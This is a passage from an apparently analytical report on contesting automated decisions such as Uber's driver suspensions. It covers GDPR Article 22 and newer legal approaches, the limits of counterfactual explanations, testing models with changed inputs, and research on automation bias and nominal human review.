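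Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes an Uber statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber now uses human review and lets drivers contest suspensions. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

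The small number of drivers may justify a smaller fine, but each of the 126 lost an account. Uber argues more convincingly that a suspension of a few hours, followed by a proper check, does much less harm than a permanent closure.

A separate lawsuit dealt with permanent closures for fraud, like the driver's in the example. Uber said that an operational risk team had made those decisions (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and a court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it could not show that their work was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court would not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information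 relevant to explaining the decisions.

The drivers won access to information about the decisions, but this did not by itself reopen their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four succeeded. Uber then failed to hand over everything the court had ordered. In October 2023 another ruling required it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

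The 2026 fine does not compensate anyone either. A digital rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, six years before the fine, and the appeal could take several more years. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by the trade publication PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

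Still, the fine may help future drivers. It came to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. Other platforms now have a financial reason to involve a person before cutting off someone's income, though they have less reason to make sure that person reviews the decision well.

Another group of claimants wants to apply Article 22 to much smaller decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a class action against Uber over the software that sets drivers' pay and offers them trips. Economists hired by the claimants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of the lawsuit. If they are roughly right, decisions that nobody would bother to appeal individually can together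 cost a driver more than a long suspension.

### A person before the decision or after it

Article 22 starts from a prohibition, but the UK has moved towards permitting automation and giving people rights afterwards. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the GDPR's three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and get human intervention.

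In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule too. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. That would have made it easier for Uber to argue that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions. The proposal would keep the right to contest such decisions.

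California's SB 947 takes the stricter approach for employment. As introduced in 2026, it would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to investigate independently. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Colorado's SB 26-189 is closer to the British approach. People who received an unfavourable decision about, for example, a job, a home or a loan would be given information about it and could correct wrong data and seek human review.

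It is not obvious which approach would serve the driver better. If a person must decide first, somebody might catch the mistake before he loses a day's pay, but the platform could also comply by having a manager approve one closure a minute. Under the British rule, he loses his income at once but can then present his footage to a reviewer. If that review happens within hours, it probably helps him more than a human decision beforehand, because the reviewer has evidence that nobody had when the software closed his account.

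However, a right that people have to invoke helps only those who know about it. A Dutch survey cited by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A prohibition also protects people who don't know about the right, at least if the regulator enforces it.

### Explanations that cannot prove a mistake

Suppose the driver asks for an explanation, and the platform tells him that his account would have stayed open if he had made fourteen long trips instead of fifteen. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests that a counterfactual explanation like this may be enough. The driver may think it absurd that he could lose his livelihood over a single trip.

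Freiesleben and colleagues show why this would not get the decision against him overturned. They grant, for the sake of argument, that two such similar drivers should get the same result. The software must then be wrong about at least one of them, but that may be the imaginary driver with fourteen trips, whose account it should also have closed.

They reach a similar conclusion about LIME, a technique that fits a simple model to the outputs of an opaque one. Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems backwards, and it may reveal a flaw in how the lender's model assesses people like her. But it doesn't follow that refusing her was a mistake, because most models have errors somewhere, and finding one in similar cases is weak evidence about a particular case.

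Huang and Grote add that many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, and the company chooses which one to give. Their example is Kenji, who would have got a job with another year's experience, but would also have got it if he had been white. The company could tell him only about the experience without saying anything false. Even an honest company is likely to do this, because software that generates these explanations usually looks for a small change that the applicant could make, and evidence of discrimination tends to involve things that people can't change.

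Giving Kenji every relevant explanation could take a lot of work. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changes to several characteristics at once as well as changes to each one alone. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 changes to test in total, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

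Simple errors in the records are much easier to find if people are shown the records. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. She might discover the error if the bank happened to tell her that a lower ratio of debt to income would have been enough, and she knew that hers was already that low. Showing her the figure would be quicker and more reliable.

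### Evidence that can change the result

Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between equally good models as grounds for reversing a decision, along with wrong data and new evidence. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the platform's developers could have ended up with any of 100 equally accurate models, of which 70 would close the driver's account and 30 would leave it open. If his trip data justify closing it, 30 of the models are wrong about him, and if they don't, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about what his data justify.

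This would tell him that the platform might easily have reached the opposite result, which no counterfactual explanation could. But the guaranteed minimum can never exceed 50%, because it is always the smaller of the two shares. It can't show on its own that a closure was more likely wrong than right, so it seems a better reason to review his case than to restore his account. The platform would also have to train the extra models, and all 100 could agree about him because they used the same faulty GPS data.

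New evidence is more useful to a driver who took a long route because a road was closed. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating, who can show her professor handwritten notes and early drafts. They prove that using extra evidence doesn't increase the average number of mistakes an ideal decision-maker makes. But scoring software built to use trip records has no place to enter a video of a roadblock, so the platform needs a person or another system to review the video and decide how much it matters.

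### Testing the software with different inputs

The driver could test whether wrong data made a difference by running the software again with the right data. Huang and Grote propose letting people query a model several times with changes they choose, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar. If five of the driver's fifteen trips looked long only because of a GPS fault, he could enter the true distances. If the software then left his account open, the platform could defend the closure only by disputing his distances or doubting its own software.

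In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people should have a legal right to do this before they go to court. One reason is that lawyers can question a human decision-maker under oath but can't question software that way. Another is that software often produces an exact score, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, so the effect of a small change in the data can be measured.

Such tests could help dishonest drivers stay just below the threshold, as could any openness about what counts as suspicious. With enough queries, someone might also reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore accept that the number of queries must be limited, although allowing fewer queries makes mistakes harder to find. For high-stakes decisions, Stewart would let licensed representatives do the testing.

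A limit on queries also makes it important to ask the right ones. Huang and Grote compare the person affected to a patient with a headache, who knows everything about his own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. A good doctor knows which questions will help find the cause. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers, who would know the software and remember earlier cases. A case worker who had already helped three drivers with GPS faults might need only one query to recognise the same problem in a fourth driver's case. Providing case workers would cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable.

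### What happens when people have evidence

Stewart looked at 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and benefits. The challengers differed in how much they had managed to learn about the systems.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
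| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the finished cases, 93% of challengers with some access succeeded, compared with 9% of those with none. In one successful case, an American regulator obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company it accused of using software to screen out older applicants. According to the regulator's complaint, the company rejected one applicant when she gave her real date of birth, but offered her an interview when she submitted an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth.

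Stewart emphasises that these figures don't show that access caused the success. People with strong claims and good lawyers are more likely to get evidence. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with good cases. Only 11 of the cases without access had finished, and one researcher classified all 168. The overall success rate of 85% is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary people who complain about software, because the sample includes published enforcement actions and leaves out most of the complaints that went nowhere.

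The six challenges that failed despite full access were all claims against online platforms. An American law known as Section 230 protects platforms from many lawsuits, so the courts had no power to act on the challengers' evidence.

Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. People may not know why they got the decision, or they may know but have no way to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to submit it. If they can appeal, the reviewer may have no clear standard to apply, and even a successful appeal may not lead to a correction. A right to an explanation addresses only the first.

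### How well people check software

Courts and regulators increasingly insist that reviewers have real power. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, as PPC Land describes it, requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when they should. But a reviewer with this power may still not notice that anything is wrong.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use flawed systems and shift blame from the officials who chose a system to the staff who operate it. He would instead require an agency to justify using the software at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before relying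 on it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) provides evidence that even experts can defer too much to automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists could see each image and were free to disagree with the suggestion. The least experienced gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

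Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined what happened when a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. One plausible reason is that they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

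People may defer to other people as much as they do to software. In Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from software or a person. A colleague who reviewed the manager's decision might therefore defer to her as readily as to the software.

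Most of this research concerns people who see the software's advice while making a decision for the first time. The driver, by contrast, would bring a specific objection and evidence to support it, which should make a reviewer's job easier. A radiologist has to spot the wrong suggestions among many right ones, but a reviewer who receives a video of a closed road knows what to check. She may do better still if she forms a view of the trips before she sees the fraud score. Having a specific objection to check is a reason to expect more from appeals than from routine approval of everything the software proposes, though none of these studies measured the difference.

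If the platform pays its reviewer by the case, or questions her whenever she reopens an account, she may learn to agree with the software without being told to. A right to human intervention doesn't usually prevent this, because the person who intervenes works for the company that made the decision.

### Review in name only

A review is nominal if a person formally looks at a case but has no realistic chance of changing the result, because she lacks the authority, the information or the time. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal thought Uber had not shown that its Kraków team did more than nominal review. A driver who gets only a nominal review still faces an unreviewable decision, as this report defines the term.

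A nominal review may be better than nothing. If the reviewer glances at 1,000 account closures and notices two of the 30 mistakes, two innocent drivers get their accounts back. She may also see that something is going wrong and tell her director. And a platform that already employs reviewers can give them more time later.

That is right if everything else stays the same, but a nominal review can change how other people behave. Suppose the platform's executives believe that reviewers will catch most mistakes, and so let the software close accounts on weaker evidence. If the software now closes 60 innocent drivers' accounts and the reviewers reopen four, 56 drivers have lost their livelihoods instead of 30. Green argues that oversight can encourage the use of bad systems, which would lead us to expect something like this. He supports the claim mainly by argument, and it would be useful to know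 how often this happens.

A nominal review can also deprive the driver of his right to contest the decision under Article 22. The article applies if the platform admits that software closed his account, but not if it persuades a court that a person did. Uber's drivers had lost that right after the 2021 ruling, until the appeal court looked more closely at what the reviewers had done. Courts can prevent this by treating a symbolic review as no review, but the driver may need a lawyer and two years to get such a ruling.

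The reviewer can also suffer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. If newspapers reported an innocent driver's case, the platform could dismiss the employee who approved the closure after a one-minute review and leave the software and the time limit unchanged.

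It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a review is nominal. A reviewer who reopens no accounts in a week may be ignoring the evidence, or the software may have made no mistakes. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. A platform could likewise put 20 closures it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's queue. If she reopened 15, drivers would have good reason to appeal to her. If she reopened one, the platform should give her more time and better information, and until it did, it should tell drivers that nobody would really look at their cases. Drivers could then go to a lawyer or look for other work instead of waiting a month for her reply.
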